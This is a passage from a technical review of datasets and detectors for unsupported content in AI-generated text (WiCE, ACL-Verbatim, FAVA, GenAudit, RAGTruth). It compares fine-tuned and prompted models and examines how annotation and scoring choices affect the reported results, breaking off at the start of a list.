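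WiCE took the union of the tokens that workers highlighted as unsupported, so one worker's mark is enough to make "Groupe" an error. It then dropped any subclaim on which a worker differed from the union by more than three tokens. This removed a quarter of the partially supported development subclaims, probably the ones that were harder to mark. The three-token limit is also loose for short spans, because the remaining subclaims have only 3.3 unsupported tokens on average. The test set has token labels for only 105 subclaims.

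Keeping several evidence sets changes the scoring. Kamoi and colleagues compute a prediction's F1 against every gold set and keep the highest:

evidence F1 = max over i of F1(predicted set, gold set i)

In the bridge example, a system that returns sentences 1 and 2 scores 1. The same correct answer would have a recall of two thirds and an F1 of 0.8 if it were scored against the union of the two annotators' choices.

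### Fine-tuned and prompted models on WiCE

To find evidence, Kamoi and colleagues fine-tuned T5-3B, the 3-billion-parameter version of T5, to score one source sentence at a time. Trained on WiCE alone, it reached an evidence F1 of 49.0 out of 100 on whole claims. Adding 128 tokens of the surrounding text raised the score to 67.4. The bus example suggests why this helped, since "It also replaces" means little by itself. On a sample of 50 claims, people scored 90.9.

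WiCE tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on judging whether a claim was fully supported, but did not test any prompted chat model on the harder task of finding the evidence. The models received three worked examples and a short extract that contained the gold evidence where there was any. The test used 100 claims and 100 subclaims.

| Model | How it was adapted | Claims judged correctly | Subclaims judged correctly |
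|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B | fine-tuning | 88 | 89 |
| GPT-4 | few-shot prompt | 77 | 92 |
| GPT-3.5 | few-shot prompt | 32 | 73 |

GPT-4 leads on subclaims by only three items, too few to mean much. It trails by more on whole claims, plausibly because overlooking one detail in a long claim makes the verdict wrong. Splitting claims into subclaims and combining the verdicts usually helped the T5 models, but Kamoi and colleagues did not try it with GPT-4. They also ran no experiments on detecting unsupported tokens, so *WiCE* provides labels for that task but no scores.

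Li and colleagues prompted Google's PaLM 2, a chat-era model, to find evidence for the fully supported WiCE subclaims. When they simply asked for a minimal set of supporting sentences, it listed 6.8 on average, while the smallest gold sets averaged 1.3. Its answer exactly matched a gold set 46% of the time.

Li and colleagues then broke the task into steps. The model first classified each sentence as giving full, partial or no support on its own. If none gave full support, a program combined the partially supporting sentences into pairs, then larger groups, and had the model check each group until one was sufficient. Exact matches rose to 64% with no change to the model's weights, so much of the earlier failure came from how the task had been posed. But the number of combinations can grow very quickly, and they consider the method too slow for a live system and better suited to building datasets.

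### ACL-Verbatim: evidence for a question

Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, directly compare prompted and trained models on finding passages relevant to a question, rather than passages that support a generated claim. Their system answers questions about research papers using only exact quotations from the ACL Anthology, a library of over 120,000 papers on language technology. Because the labels record relevance, the tests of sufficiency and minimality don't apply. For example, a sentence saying that the records of a bridge's opening were lost is relevant to the question of when it opened, but doesn't support any date.

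A language model wrote the queries by composing questions about passages from the papers and then shortening them into search terms. For each query, a search engine returned five passages. This produced 4,530 pairs of query and passage, but members of the research team annotated only 100, from 20 queries. They decided whether each passage was relevant and, if so, highlighted the most useful spans. They found 47 passages relevant and marked 78 gold spans in them. The other 53 passages had no gold spans.

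Recski and colleagues trained a ModernBERT encoder with 150 million parameters to label each token as evidence or not, using roughly 21,000 training pairs labeled by a chat model, Qwen 3.6 35B. They scored every system on the words it selected, pooled across all 100 passages. The last column below gives the share of gold spans where a system found at least 80% of the span.

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Gold spans mostly found |
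|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on ACL papers | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 | 37.2 |
| ModernBERT, trained on several domains | 63.0 | 36.6 | 46.3 | 32.1 |
| GLM-5, default prompt | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 | 34.6 |
| Mistral Small, default prompt | 40.4 | 56.0 | 46.9 | 39.7 |
| Mistral Small, paragraph prompt | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, default prompt | 44.7 | 40.9 | 42.7 | 25.6 |
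| Qwen 3.6 35B, paragraph prompt | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 | 51.3 |
| Nemotron-120B, default prompt | 34.1 | 50.9 | 40.9 | 43.6 |
| Nemotron-120B, paragraph prompt | 30.2 | 62.7 | 40.7 | 62.8 |

The default prompt asks for exact text that explicitly addresses the question. The paragraph prompt asks for everything a researcher would highlight to justify the answer, including sentences that set up or interpret the main point, preferably as one continuous passage. The paragraph prompt raised recall by 12 to 17 points in all three models tested with both prompts, and lowered precision by 4 to 6 points. F1 barely changed for Mistral and Nemotron, so it is a poor guide for choosing between the prompts. Someone who wants complete evidence would much prefer the paragraph prompt.

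The trained model's advantage is in precision, and much of it comes from marking nothing in irrelevant passages. It marked nothing in 60 of the 100 passages, while Mistral with the paragraph prompt marked nothing in 35. The trained model also beat Qwen, the model that had labelled its training data. Just over half of the training pairs contained no evidence, which may have taught the trained model to leave passages unmarked, though Recski and colleagues did not test this.

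Its lead over the best prompted model is less secure than it looks in the table. The F1 of 53.6 comes from marking every token with a probability above 0.2, which was the best of four thresholds on the same 100 passages. The score is 49.3 at the more usual threshold of 0.5, almost level with GLM-5's 48.7. Twenty queries is also a very small sample, and Recski and colleagues did not measure how well their annotators agreed. None of the prompted models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Still, the result shows that a very small model can compete with much larger ones at this task after training on labels that took no human time.

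### Sentences, spans or passages

WiCE identifies evidence by sentence number and ACL-Verbatim marks it as free spans, while many systems that cite sources point to a whole passage or document. The choice affects what annotators have to do and what a reader can check.

Whole passages are the easiest to label, since the annotator only has to say whether each one is relevant, but the reader then has to find the useful part. In one ACL-Verbatim passage of 4,700 characters, the useful part was a single sentence of 92 characters.

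Marking evidence by sentence number takes more work. A WiCE worker took about five minutes per claim and was paid $0.75 for the verdicts, evidence and unsupported tokens together, so a test claim with five workers cost $3.75. But the units are fixed, which makes it easy to compare annotators and store alternative sets of evidence, and a model can't misquote a sentence it cites by number. However, a single sentence can lack context, and models also handle single sentences badly. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models cite numbered blocks of 1 to 32 sentences, and citation quality usually peaked at blocks of four to eight. When a model cited 8 to 15 single sentences for one statement, only 30–39% of them were relevant. Larger blocks do better partly because the scoring accepts a block if anything in it is relevant.

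Free spans require the most judgement, because the annotator also has to decide where each one starts and stops. Prompted models have trouble quoting them. Wright, Mujahid and colleagues (2025), in *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization*, found that only 11% of GPT-4o-mini's evidence quotations matched the source exactly, although 96% matched at least half. Fine-tuning Mistral Nemo raised its exact matches from 5% to 82%. *LAQuer* (2025) describes the usual fix for prompted models, which is to search for an approximate match to the quotation and then retry up to five times. Token classifiers such as ModernBERT don't have this trouble with quoting.

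Short spans seem to save readers time. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) timed people checking machine-written text against its citations. Checking took 22 seconds for summaries and 35 for answers when the citations were short spans, compared with 47 and 59 when they were whole documents. The two kinds of citation came from different systems, so the texts also differed. Short spans fully supported 80% of summary sentences, compared with 89% for whole documents. When a span didn't give full support, the rest was often in the same source sentence or the next one, so a reader who can open the surrounding text loses little.

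*Attribution Gradients* (2025) reports a lab study of such a design, in which a citation opens first into an excerpt and then into the sources the excerpt cites. Participants revised AI-written claims substantially better with this design than with a tool for chatting with papers, and the effort was similar. This favours narrow labels in a dataset, because a program can widen a span to its sentence or passage when a reader wants more, whereas narrowing a passage to the right sentence takes another round of annotation.

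## FAVA and GenAudit: detection by correcting the text

Someone who finds an unsupported span usually wants to fix it too. FAVA and GenAudit, two systems from 2024, combine detection and correction. Each uses a model trained to write a corrected version of a text, and whatever the model deletes or replaces counts as flagged. The model doesn't need a special way to mark spans, and any faulty text paired with its correction can serve as a training example.

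FAVA marks its deletions and replacements with tags in the text. GenAudit writes a corrected sentence without tags, and a program compares it with the original word by word.

A prompted model can also work this way, though it doesn't clearly help. Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, gave OpenAI's reasoning model o1 an answer and search results and told it to correct the answer with as few changes as possible. The changed words had a character IoU of 0.53 with the human labels. When the smaller GPT-4o-mini quoted the false parts instead, it scored 0.56 and used much less computation.

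### FAVA's error types

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, built FAVA for answers to open questions, where the user supplies no source. FAVA searches Wikipedia and uses the top five passages as the source. It sorts errors into six types, which the paper illustrates with the footballer Lionel Messi:

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
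|---|---|---|
| Entity | one name, date or similar detail | Messi was born on June 12 (it was June 24) |
| Relation | a verb, preposition or adjective | Messi acquired the club PSG (PSG acquired him) |
| Contradictory | the whole statement | Messi never captained Argentina |
| Invented | the thing described does not exist | Messi's famous "airplane kick" |
| Subjective | the statement is an opinion | Messi is the best player in the world |
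| Unverifiable | a search neither confirms nor refutes it | Messi sings to his family in his free time |

FAVA replaces the wrong words in the first two types and marks the other four for deletion. The "unverifiable" type depends heavily on the search, because a true statement falls into it if the search missed the page with the evidence.

Mishra and colleagues built a test set for detectors called FavaBench. They put 200 questions to ChatGPT and two sizes of Llama-2 and had 20 students annotate the answers, with two students per answer. They report 75.1% agreement on whether a sentence contained an error, but only 60.3% on the error's exact type. Between 60% and 70% of each model's answers had at least one error.

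### Training on inserted errors

FAVA's 35,074 training examples contain injected errors, which Mishra and colleagues made in three steps:

1. They took passages from Wikipedia and had ChatGPT rewrite most of them in another genre, such as a tweet or a speech, so that the detector would not see only encyclopedia prose. About 5,000 examples came from question-and-answer pairs instead.
2. ChatGPT or GPT-4 inserted errors of one type at a time, tagging each change. ChatGPT had confused the types when it had to insert several at once.
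3. A program removed the tags to get a faulty text, the model's input. It then reversed the changes, so that the target output marked each inserted error for deletion and restored the original words.

The Wikipedia examples contain an average of 3.1 errors each. Each example comes with the original passage and four other retrieved passages in random order, so the model has to find the relevant one. Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat 7B on the examples.

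People rated 50 of the examples from 0 to 2, and the errors averaged 1.66 for following the definitions and 1.36 for being realistic. Errors inserted all in a single step had scored 1.1 and 0.9. The inserted errors were reasonably good, but raters could still find many that a model would be unlikely to make on its own.

### FAVA against ChatGPT and GPT-4

Mishra and colleagues considered span boundaries too subjective to score automatically. In their main test, a detector gets credit for finding an error of the right type in the right sentence, regardless of which words it marks. The chat models received definitions of the six types and two worked examples.

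| Detector | Retrieved passages | F1 on ChatGPT's answers | F1 on Llama-2-70B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | no | 18.8 | 24.1 |
| ChatGPT | yes | 24.4 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4 | no | 34.2 | 42.5 |
| FAVA | yes | 48.1 | 47.2 |

GPT-4 ran without retrieved passages because including them would have cost too much. This makes its comparison with FAVA unfair. Retrieved passages raised ChatGPT's score by 5.6 points on one set of answers and 3.7 on the other. A similar gain for GPT-4 would leave FAVA about eight points ahead on ChatGPT's answers and only one point ahead on Llama's.

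The passages also seem to help in a simpler test, which is to detect whether a sentence has an error of any type. On ChatGPT's answers, ChatGPT with passages scored 64.8 and GPT-4 without them scored 60.8. FAVA scored 79.6, well above ChatGPT with passages, the only chat model that had the same evidence.

The six types put the prompted models at a further disadvantage, since these models had to learn the distinctions from a page of instructions. One worked example in the prompt is doubtful, because it labels a sentence about a novel's readership "contradictory" although nothing in the accompanying reference text contradicts it.

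People also checked 50 outputs from FAVA and from ChatGPT with passages, without knowing which system had produced them. They judged 55.7% of FAVA's detections correct, compared with 23.9% of ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT edited biographies it had written, their score on an automatic measure of factual accuracy fell from 66.7 to 62.7 when it was given passages and to 58.6 when it wasn't. FAVA's edits raised the score to 70.0.

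FAVA did less well in later tests. In the SHAM-Bench experiments, Huang and Lane measured overlap with the human spans and found an average F1 of 0.381 for FAVA and 0.498 for a prompted GPT-5-mini. FAVA scored only 0.235 on FavaBench, its own benchmark. Even the best detector reached just 0.327 there, so the labels or the retrieved evidence are probably part of the problem.

FAVA's best results in that comparison, 0.761 on RAGTruth's summaries and 0.695 on its question-answering responses, also need careful interpretation, because the averages appear to give a detector a perfect score for each error-free text it leaves unmarked. About 71% of RAGTruth's question-answering responses contain no errors, so a detector that never marked anything would score around 0.71 on them if the test portion has a similar share.

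The training method has held up better than the original model. Tan, Huang and Wu (2025), in *FRED*, applied it to newer models and compared them with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. On FAVA's synthetic data, a fine-tuned Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, reached a detection F1 of 79.8, against 69.8 for o3. But o3 corrected the texts better. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, the factual accuracy score rose from 34.4 before editing to 92.6 after o3's edits and 85.1 after Phi-4's. Since o3 repaired more of the text, it presumably recognised more of the errors. Phi-4's higher detection score may therefore owe a lot to practice with the tags and error types. Tan and colleagues note that o3 followed the format less consistently.

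### GenAudit's input and output

GenAudit checks a text against a document that the user supplies. Krishna and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *USB*, trained it on USB's Wikipedia articles and hand-corrected summaries. The model handles one summary sentence at a time, called the claim. It receives an instruction, the article with its sentences numbered, the summary's earlier sentences for context, and finally the claim. It then writes the numbers of the supporting sentences, followed by a revised claim.

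In the Micheal Ward example, the claim is that his films include "Blue Story" (2018) and "The Old Guard" (2020). The target output is 18, the number of the article sentence about his leading role in *Blue Story*, followed by the revision:

> His films include "Blue Story".

The claim has 11 words, excluding punctuation. The revision keeps five, so the other six count as flagged: "2018", "and", "The", "Old", "Guard" and "2020".

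Because scoring is by words, some differences between corrections don't affect the score. Suppose a model changes 2018 to 2019 instead of deleting the date, and also removes the second film. It has replaced or deleted the same six words, so its F1 for detection is still 1. Changes of style do lower the score. The revision "He appeared in 'Blue Story'" removes the six unsupported words but also replaces "His films include", so nine words count as flagged and precision drops to 0.67.

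Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned six models and prompted two chat models, giving GPT-3.5 eight worked examples and GPT-4 four. On the USB test data, the results were:

| Model | How it was adapted | Error precision | Error recall | Error F1 | Evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | fine-tuning | 84.5 | 80.4 | 82.4 | 83.7 |
| Flan-UL2 | fine-tuning | 87.4 | 76.5 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| Flan-T5-XL | fine-tuning | 87.1 | 73.0 | 79.4 | 82.2 |
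| Mistral-7B | fine-tuning | 73.3 | 80.5 | 76.8 | 78.8 |
| Falcon-7B | fine-tuning | 61.5 | 69.0 | 65.1 | 56.9 |
| Llama2-7B | fine-tuning | 39.2 | 74.9 | 51.4 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4 | few-shot prompt | 63.9 | 38.0 | 47.6 | 50.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | few-shot prompt | 48.6 | 38.8 | 43.1 | 48.2 |

Every fine-tuned model beat both chat models, but Llama2-7B beat GPT-4 by less than four points, and three in five of the words Llama2-7B flagged were actually supported. Mistral-7B, which has the same size and general design, scored 25 points higher than Llama2-7B after the same training. Fine-tuning alone was therefore not enough to make a good detector, and the choice of starting model mattered a lot.

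In the evidence task, GPT-4 found 74% of the gold sentences, but only 39% of the sentences it listed were gold. Some of the others may also have been good evidence, since USB's labels include only the minimal set of sentences one worker chose.

### GPT-3.5 at 7.8 and at 43.1

GPT-3.5 scored 7.8 for marking unsupported spans in *USB* and 43.1 for finding wrong words here. *USB* also includes a correction task, which helps to explain the difference:

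| Experiment | Output | Score | GPT-3.5 | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB, span task | sentence with tags | exact-span F1 | 7.8 | 64.9 |
| USB, correction task | rewritten sentence | exact match with the gold sentence | 3.3 | 35.1 |
| GenAudit | evidence and rewritten sentence | word-level F1 | 43.1 | 79.4 |

GPT-3.5 scored even lower on the correction task, where it only had to write a sentence, so awkward tags were not its only problem. The score was low because a correction gets credit only if it matches the worker's sentence exactly. Human comparisons in *USB* were more mixed. People judged that GPT-3.5 had removed more unsupported material in 38% of pairs and Flan-T5-XL in 18%. But GPT-3.5 had also removed more correct information in 24% of pairs, against 3% for Flan-T5-XL, and added more new facts in 67%, against 2%, even though the prompt had told it to add nothing. GPT-3.5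 was therefore finding many of the errors but rewriting too much to get credit under exact matching.

Scoring by words gives partial credit for such a correction. It also ignores words that the model adds without replacing anything, so some of GPT-3.5's extra facts don't lower its score. The scoring method is probably the largest reason for the higher score, but the two papers don't give enough information to measure its effect. Scoring the same GPT-3.5 outputs both ways would have measured it.

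The output form may still account for part of the change. Chat models are trained on many examples of rewriting sentences and few of copying them with `[]` tags. GenAudit's format requires the model to list evidence before it revises the claim, so the list can guide the revision.

The prompts differed in other ways. USB's span task gave GPT-3.5 only the selected evidence sentences and 16 short examples, while GenAudit gave it the article and eight examples. Searching an article is harder, but the surrounding sentences can explain a phrase such as "the same year". USB also tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, while GenAudit used a June version that could take about four times as much text.

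Finally, the test sets differed. Krishna and colleagues used 94% of USB's documents for training and 3%, or about 60 documents, for testing, while the original test set had more than 800. A set of 60 could well be a little easier or harder than average, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of 35 points. The larger training set helps only the fine-tuned models, so it cannot explain GPT-3.5's rise.

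Prompted models don't always overedit. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) tested three prompted models that had to both find and correct the errors in a summary. On a dataset of human corrections, their corrected summaries were about as good as a fine-tuned editor's and closer in wording to the human corrections.

### Summaries from eight models

People wrote all the claims in USB, so Krishna and colleagues also tested GenAudit on text from language models. They had eight models summarise the same 30 BBC news articles, 30 transcripts of doctors' appointments and 30 Reddit posts. Overall, about 4% of the words in the summaries were wrong, but the rate varied by model from 1.1% for GPT-3.5 to 21.8% for Falcon-7B.

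| Detector | How it was adapted | Precision | Recall | Words deleted | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | fine-tuned on USB | 95.0 | 40.4 | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Flan-T5-XL | fine-tuned on USB | 74.2 | 25.8 | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Mistral-7B | fine-tuned on USB | 45.2 | 35.1 | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | few-shot prompt | 28.5 | 40.7 | 5.7% | 8.8% |
| FAVA | fine-tuned on injected errors | 31.3 | 14.2 | 1.8% | 0.4% |

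Flan-UL2 and GPT-4 found about the same share of the wrong words, but GPT-4 changed more than three times as many words. Flan-UL2's flags were almost always correct, but it missed three-fifths of the wrong words. Its recall was 55% on news and 23% on Reddit posts.

These figures need a large caveat because the gold labels came from two professional proofreaders who accepted or rejected each of Flan-UL2's own edits and then looked for errors it had missed. A debatable deletion by Flan-UL2 became a gold label if the proofreader let it pass, and when another detector found a real error that both Flan-UL2 and the proofreader had missed, it counted as a false alarm.

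Other studies suggest that such effects can be substantial. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that 410 annotators in an experiment readily adopted a model's suggestions. Scoring the model against the resulting labels raised its F1 by as much as 0.56 for some categories. Those tasks were subjective, and checking a summary against a document should leave less room for influence.

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) is closer to GenAudit's case, since clinical experts in the study marked spans in medical text. Experts who saw suggestions corrected the bad ones but added fewer spans of their own. Their recall of nontrivial spans fell by an average of 12% between the two stages of the study, while it rose by 4% among those without suggestions. If the proofreaders behaved similarly, they would have rejected Flan-UL2's bad edits but overlooked some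 of the errors it missed. Its measured precision would then be more trustworthy than its measured recall, and its true recall would be below 40%.

GenAudit's own results contain another hint of bias. Flan-UL2 and Flan-T5-XL had almost the same precision on USB's independent labels (87.4 and 87.1), but they were 21 points apart on the labels that started from Flan-UL2's suggestions. The labels may not explain the whole gap, because Flan-UL2 is the larger model and may cope better with unfamiliar text. The two proofreaders agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but both had seen the same suggestions, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias.

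The evidence scores have the same weakness. Precision was 95% and recall 91%, and the proofreaders judged the evidence sufficient for 86% of sentences. These results are still encouraging for a model trained only on Wikipedia, because a person can quickly check a suggested sentence, and a missed one matters less if the rest of the evidence is sufficient.

GPT-4 did better than GenAudit on SummEdits, a benchmark whose labels had no connection to Flan-UL2. SummEdits tests whether a model can tell if a summary contains any error, using documents from ten datasets and errors that a model deliberately inserted. A summary counted as faulty if GenAudit suggested any edit. GenAudit's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faulty and sound summaries, was 74.7%, compared with 82.1% for a prompted GPT-4 and 90.9% for people. GPT-4 only had to judge each summary, so it could not lose points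 by rewriting. It seems to have been better than GenAudit at detecting errors but more prone to changing other parts of the sentence when it made corrections.

### Thresholded editing

Someone checking a medical summary may prefer several false alarms to one missed error. Krishna and colleagues therefore devised a way for GenAudit to suggest more edits without retraining. The method uses the probability the model assigns to each token as it writes the revision. A word copied from the claim may be unsupported if the model gave it a low probability.

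1. The model writes its usual revision, choosing the most probable token each time.
2. The program goes through the revision from the start until it reaches a token whose probability is no higher than a chosen threshold.
3. It replaces that token with the next most probable one.
4. The model completes the sentence from there.
5. The program compares the new version with the old one and keeps only the change at that position. It discards any later changes.
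6. It moves past the change and repeats the process until it reaches the end.

Suppose the model has removed the cost from the invented bridge answer but left "carries four rail lines", with a probability of 0.6 for "four". Because this is below the threshold of 0.7, the program tries the next most probable token, "two", and the model completes the sentence as "two rail tracks". The program replaces "four" with "two" but keeps "lines", because the change to "tracks" is a separate, later edit. A higher threshold leads to more edits.

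On the eight-model summaries, this raised Flan-UL2's recall from about 40% to 60%, while precision fell from 95% to 40%. Because errors are rare, that precision is still much higher than random flagging would give. Flagging extra words at random would cut precision to about 28% by the time recall reached 43%, and to about 7% at a recall of 60%, according to the formula Krishna and colleagues derive for this baseline. Flagging the low-probability tokens without having the model write an alternative worked less well than the full procedure.

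### The user study

Krishna and colleagues also tested whether GenAudit helps people find errors. They had GPT-3.5 summarise BBC articles and then insert subtle errors, because its ordinary summaries contained too few errors. Participants had three minutes to check each summary. They found 79.4% of the wrong words when shown GenAudit's edits and evidence, compared with 62.2% without them.

The gold labels here came from the inserted errors, so they did not depend on Flan-UL2's suggestions. But the study had only four checkers, whom Krishna and colleagues chose from 23 candidates because they did best in a trial. The four checked 96 summaries, half of them with GenAudit. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.02), but a test on 96 summaries gives little evidence of how much other people would vary. Less skilled checkers might benefit more from GenAudit, or might accept more of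 its bad suggestions.

The material also suited GenAudit, which had its highest recall on news articles. Krishna and colleagues report no precision for the participants, so it is unclear whether the tool also led them to wrongly mark more words. They also do not separate the errors that GenAudit flagged from those it missed. The clinical study gives reason to examine the missed errors in particular, because people who rely on suggestions may search less carefully for other errors.

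## RAGTruth: human labels on 17,790 model answers, and what they missed

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents relevant to a user's request and puts them in a language model's prompt. The model uses these documents to write its answer. The documents may contain facts newer or more specialised than anything in the model's training data.

Models that are given the right documents still add information that isn't in them. To measure this, Niu and colleagues collected 17,790 responses from six models for their corpus, RAGTruth. Annotators marked 14,289 unsupported spans in 7,664 of the responses (43.1%). The models made these errors on their own, unlike the errors in USB and in FAVA's training data. Many later detectors were trained on RAGTruth's labels, so gaps in the labels can affect those detectors too.

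### Three tasks and six models

For the question-answering task, Niu and colleagues took 989 questions about daily life from MS MARCO, a dataset built from web searches, and kept three retrieved passages for each. They told the models to rely strictly on the passages and to say so if the answer wasn't there. For data-to-text writing, the models received Yelp's JSON data on each of 1,033 restaurants and nightlife venues, with up to three customer reviews, and wrote an overview of 100 to 200 words. For the third task, they summarised 943 news articles. Only the first task involves retrieval in the usual sense, but all three require the model to stick to a source.

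Each source went to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama-2 and Mistral-7B.

| Task | Responses | With an unsupported span | Spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 5,934 | 29.1% | 2,927 |
| Data-to-text writing | 6,198 | 68.6% | 9,290 |
| News summaries | 5,658 | 29.8% | 2,072 |

The restaurant texts contain 65% of the spans, and many of these occur because the models handled the JSON data inconsistently. The two OpenAI models account for only 7% of the spans. A detector trained on RAGTruth therefore learns mostly from the mistakes of four open models from 2023.

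### Four types of error

Annotators gave each span one of four types. These examples are from the paper's appendix:

| Type | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | the restaurant does not take reservations | it "takes reservations" |
| Subtle conflict | the government can refuse a "disparaging" trademark | the word becomes "disqualified" |
| Evident baseless information | the restaurant offers takeout | it offers "takeout and delivery" |
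| Subtle baseless information | a reviewer praises the "amazing happy hour" | happy hour is daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in question answering. The difference between evident and subtle is hard to see in the last two rows, since invented opening times seem at least as blatant as an invented delivery service. This ambiguity doesn't affect most detection scores, because experimenters usually merge the four types into one.

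### How the annotators worked

Niu and colleagues hired annotators through a professional vendor at $25 an hour. All had a bachelor's degree in English, communications or a related field. Annotators saw the source and all six responses on one page. Two annotators labelled each response independently, with a third review if their labels differed considerably.

The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. If each flagged about 43% of the responses, they would agree on 51% by chance, so the response figure corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.83, which is high. The span figure is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't explain when two spans count as the same.

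Annotators can also agree because both overlooked the same error. If neither notices a wrong number, they agree that the response is fine, and it doesn't get a third review.

### Two conventions

To match RAGTruth's labels, a detector has to count facts the source doesn't mention as errors, even if they are true. It also has to read an empty data field as "unknown" rather than "no". Annotators flagged 1,928 spans, or 13.5% of the total, as "implicit_true" because they stated facts that may be true, such as that a restaurant takes credit cards. The share was 29% in question answering.

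Niu and colleagues chose the rule on empty fields because their data normally record a negative as "False" or "No". The rule accounts for 1,642 labelled spans, including 209 of the 354 that annotators found in GPT-4's restaurant texts. Reading an empty field as "no" would therefore remove most of GPT-4's labelled errors on that task.

### The original comparison

Niu and colleagues set aside 150 sources from each task for testing, which gave 2,700 responses. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on the rest, for a single pass through the data, to write out a response's unsupported spans. They prompted GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo to do the same without training. The scores are out of 100:

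| Detector | Character precision | Character recall | Character F1 | Response-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 55.6 | 50.2 | 52.7 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 18.4 | 60.9 | 28.3 | 63.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | 7.8 | 35.3 | 12.8 | 52.9 |

GPT-4-turbo found more of the unsupported text than the fine-tuned model, but less than a fifth of the text it marked counted as unsupported. On summaries, the fine-tuned model found 30.8% of the unsupported characters, while GPT-4-turbo found 65.4%. Only one in seven of the corpus's spans comes from a summary, so the fine-tuned model may have been trained on too few examples.

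The pooled response-level scores overstate how well every detector works, because restaurant texts are so often faulty. Across the whole corpus, a rule that flags every restaurant text and nothing else has an F1 of 61, close to GPT-4-turbo's 63.4. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, compared this rule with ReDeEP, a detector that uses a model's internal activity. They measured AUC, the probability that a faulty response gets a higher score than a sound one. On Llama-2-7B's responses, the rule reached 0.71 and two versions of ReDeEP reached 0.73 and 0.75. On restaurant texts alone, one of those versions fell to 0.40, worse than guessing.

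The fine-tuned Llama also beat GPT-4-turbo within each task, so its overall lead doesn't come from pooling the tasks. Its response-level F1 was 88.1 against 78.3 on restaurant texts and 59.1 against 47.6 on summaries. On restaurant texts, GPT-4-turbo had 100% recall and 64.3% precision, so it must have flagged nearly all of them.

Niu and colleagues' detector was imperfect, but it still helped them choose between a Llama-2-7B response and a Mistral-7B response for each of 450 sources. Choosing at random gave a faulty response 52.4% of the time, and choosing the response with fewer detected spans reduced this to 41.1%. Accepting only responses with no detected spans reduced it further to 19.3%, but left 122 sources without an acceptable response.

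### What the prompt told GPT-4

The prompts listed two kinds of span to find: text that directly contradicts the source, and information "not substantiated by or inferred from" it. The restaurant prompt also specified that an empty value means unknown, not "no", so GPT-4-turbo was given the second convention. No prompt explicitly included the rule that true facts count as errors when the source omits them, although the definition of baseless information implies it.

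The exemption for inferences conflicts with the annotators' rules, which count inferred details as subtle baseless information. GPT-4-turbo was told to let some of these details pass, while the fine-tuned model had thousands of labels to learn from. But this conflict would make GPT-4-turbo mark too little, so it doesn't explain the model's main problem, which was marking too much. That more likely happened because the prompts included no worked examples, didn't ask for short spans, and told the model to list spans if there were "potential hallucinations", which may have encouraged it to report doubtful cases.

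### How missing labels change a score

All these scores depend on the human labels being complete. Suppose an annotator reading the invented bridge answer marks "four" but overlooks "cost $4 million". A detector that marks both spans then has a character precision of 4/19, or 0.21, even though both are unsupported, while a detector that marks only "four" gets a perfect score.

Adding the missing label raises the first detector's precision to 1. The second detector's precision stays at 1, but its recall falls from 1 to 0.21. So when labels are missing, a detector that finds the unlabelled errors scores too low on precision, and one that misses them scores too high on recall. This can favour fine-tuned detectors, because a model trained on labels with similar gaps may learn to leave the same kinds of errors unmarked.

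Published scores suggest that RAGTruth's test set has sparser labels than the rest of the corpus. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports precision, recall and accuracy for several detectors on the question-answering test set. These figures imply that about 18% of its responses have a label, compared with 29.1% of question-answering responses in the full corpus. Combining them with the original paper's scores gives roughly 940 labelled responses out of 2,700 across all tasks, or 35%, compared with 43% in the full corpus. A random sample of 150 sources per task should rarely differ that much. Annotators may have been less thorough or more lenient with the test responses, but the figures can't show which.

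### RAGTruth-Enhance

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, relabelled 2,675 of the test responses and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. A language model first audited every response, and they kept the original label in the 1,129 cases where the model agreed with it. They inspected 70 of these cases and found more than 98% correct, which means at most one mistake. With a sample that small, several dozen of the 1,129 labels could still be wrong.

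The model disagreed with the original labels in the other 1,546 cases. Two members of the research team independently reviewed each case and discussed their differences, after which fewer than 0.5% remained in dispute. They added 3,540 spans, including at least one in each of 676 responses that previously had none. Yu and colleagues count 1.68 times as many faulty responses under the new labels, which would raise the faulty share from about 35% to nearly 60%.

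The paper gives 1,546 as both the number of cases the model flagged and the number where the new labels differ from the old. If both figures are right, the reviewers never sided entirely with the original annotators against the model. That could mean the model performed impressively, or that the reviewers relied on it too much, as the clinical experts did with automated suggestions. A blind review, in which the reviewers didn't know which label came from the model, would have been more convincing.

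Four patterns account for 90% of the added spans:

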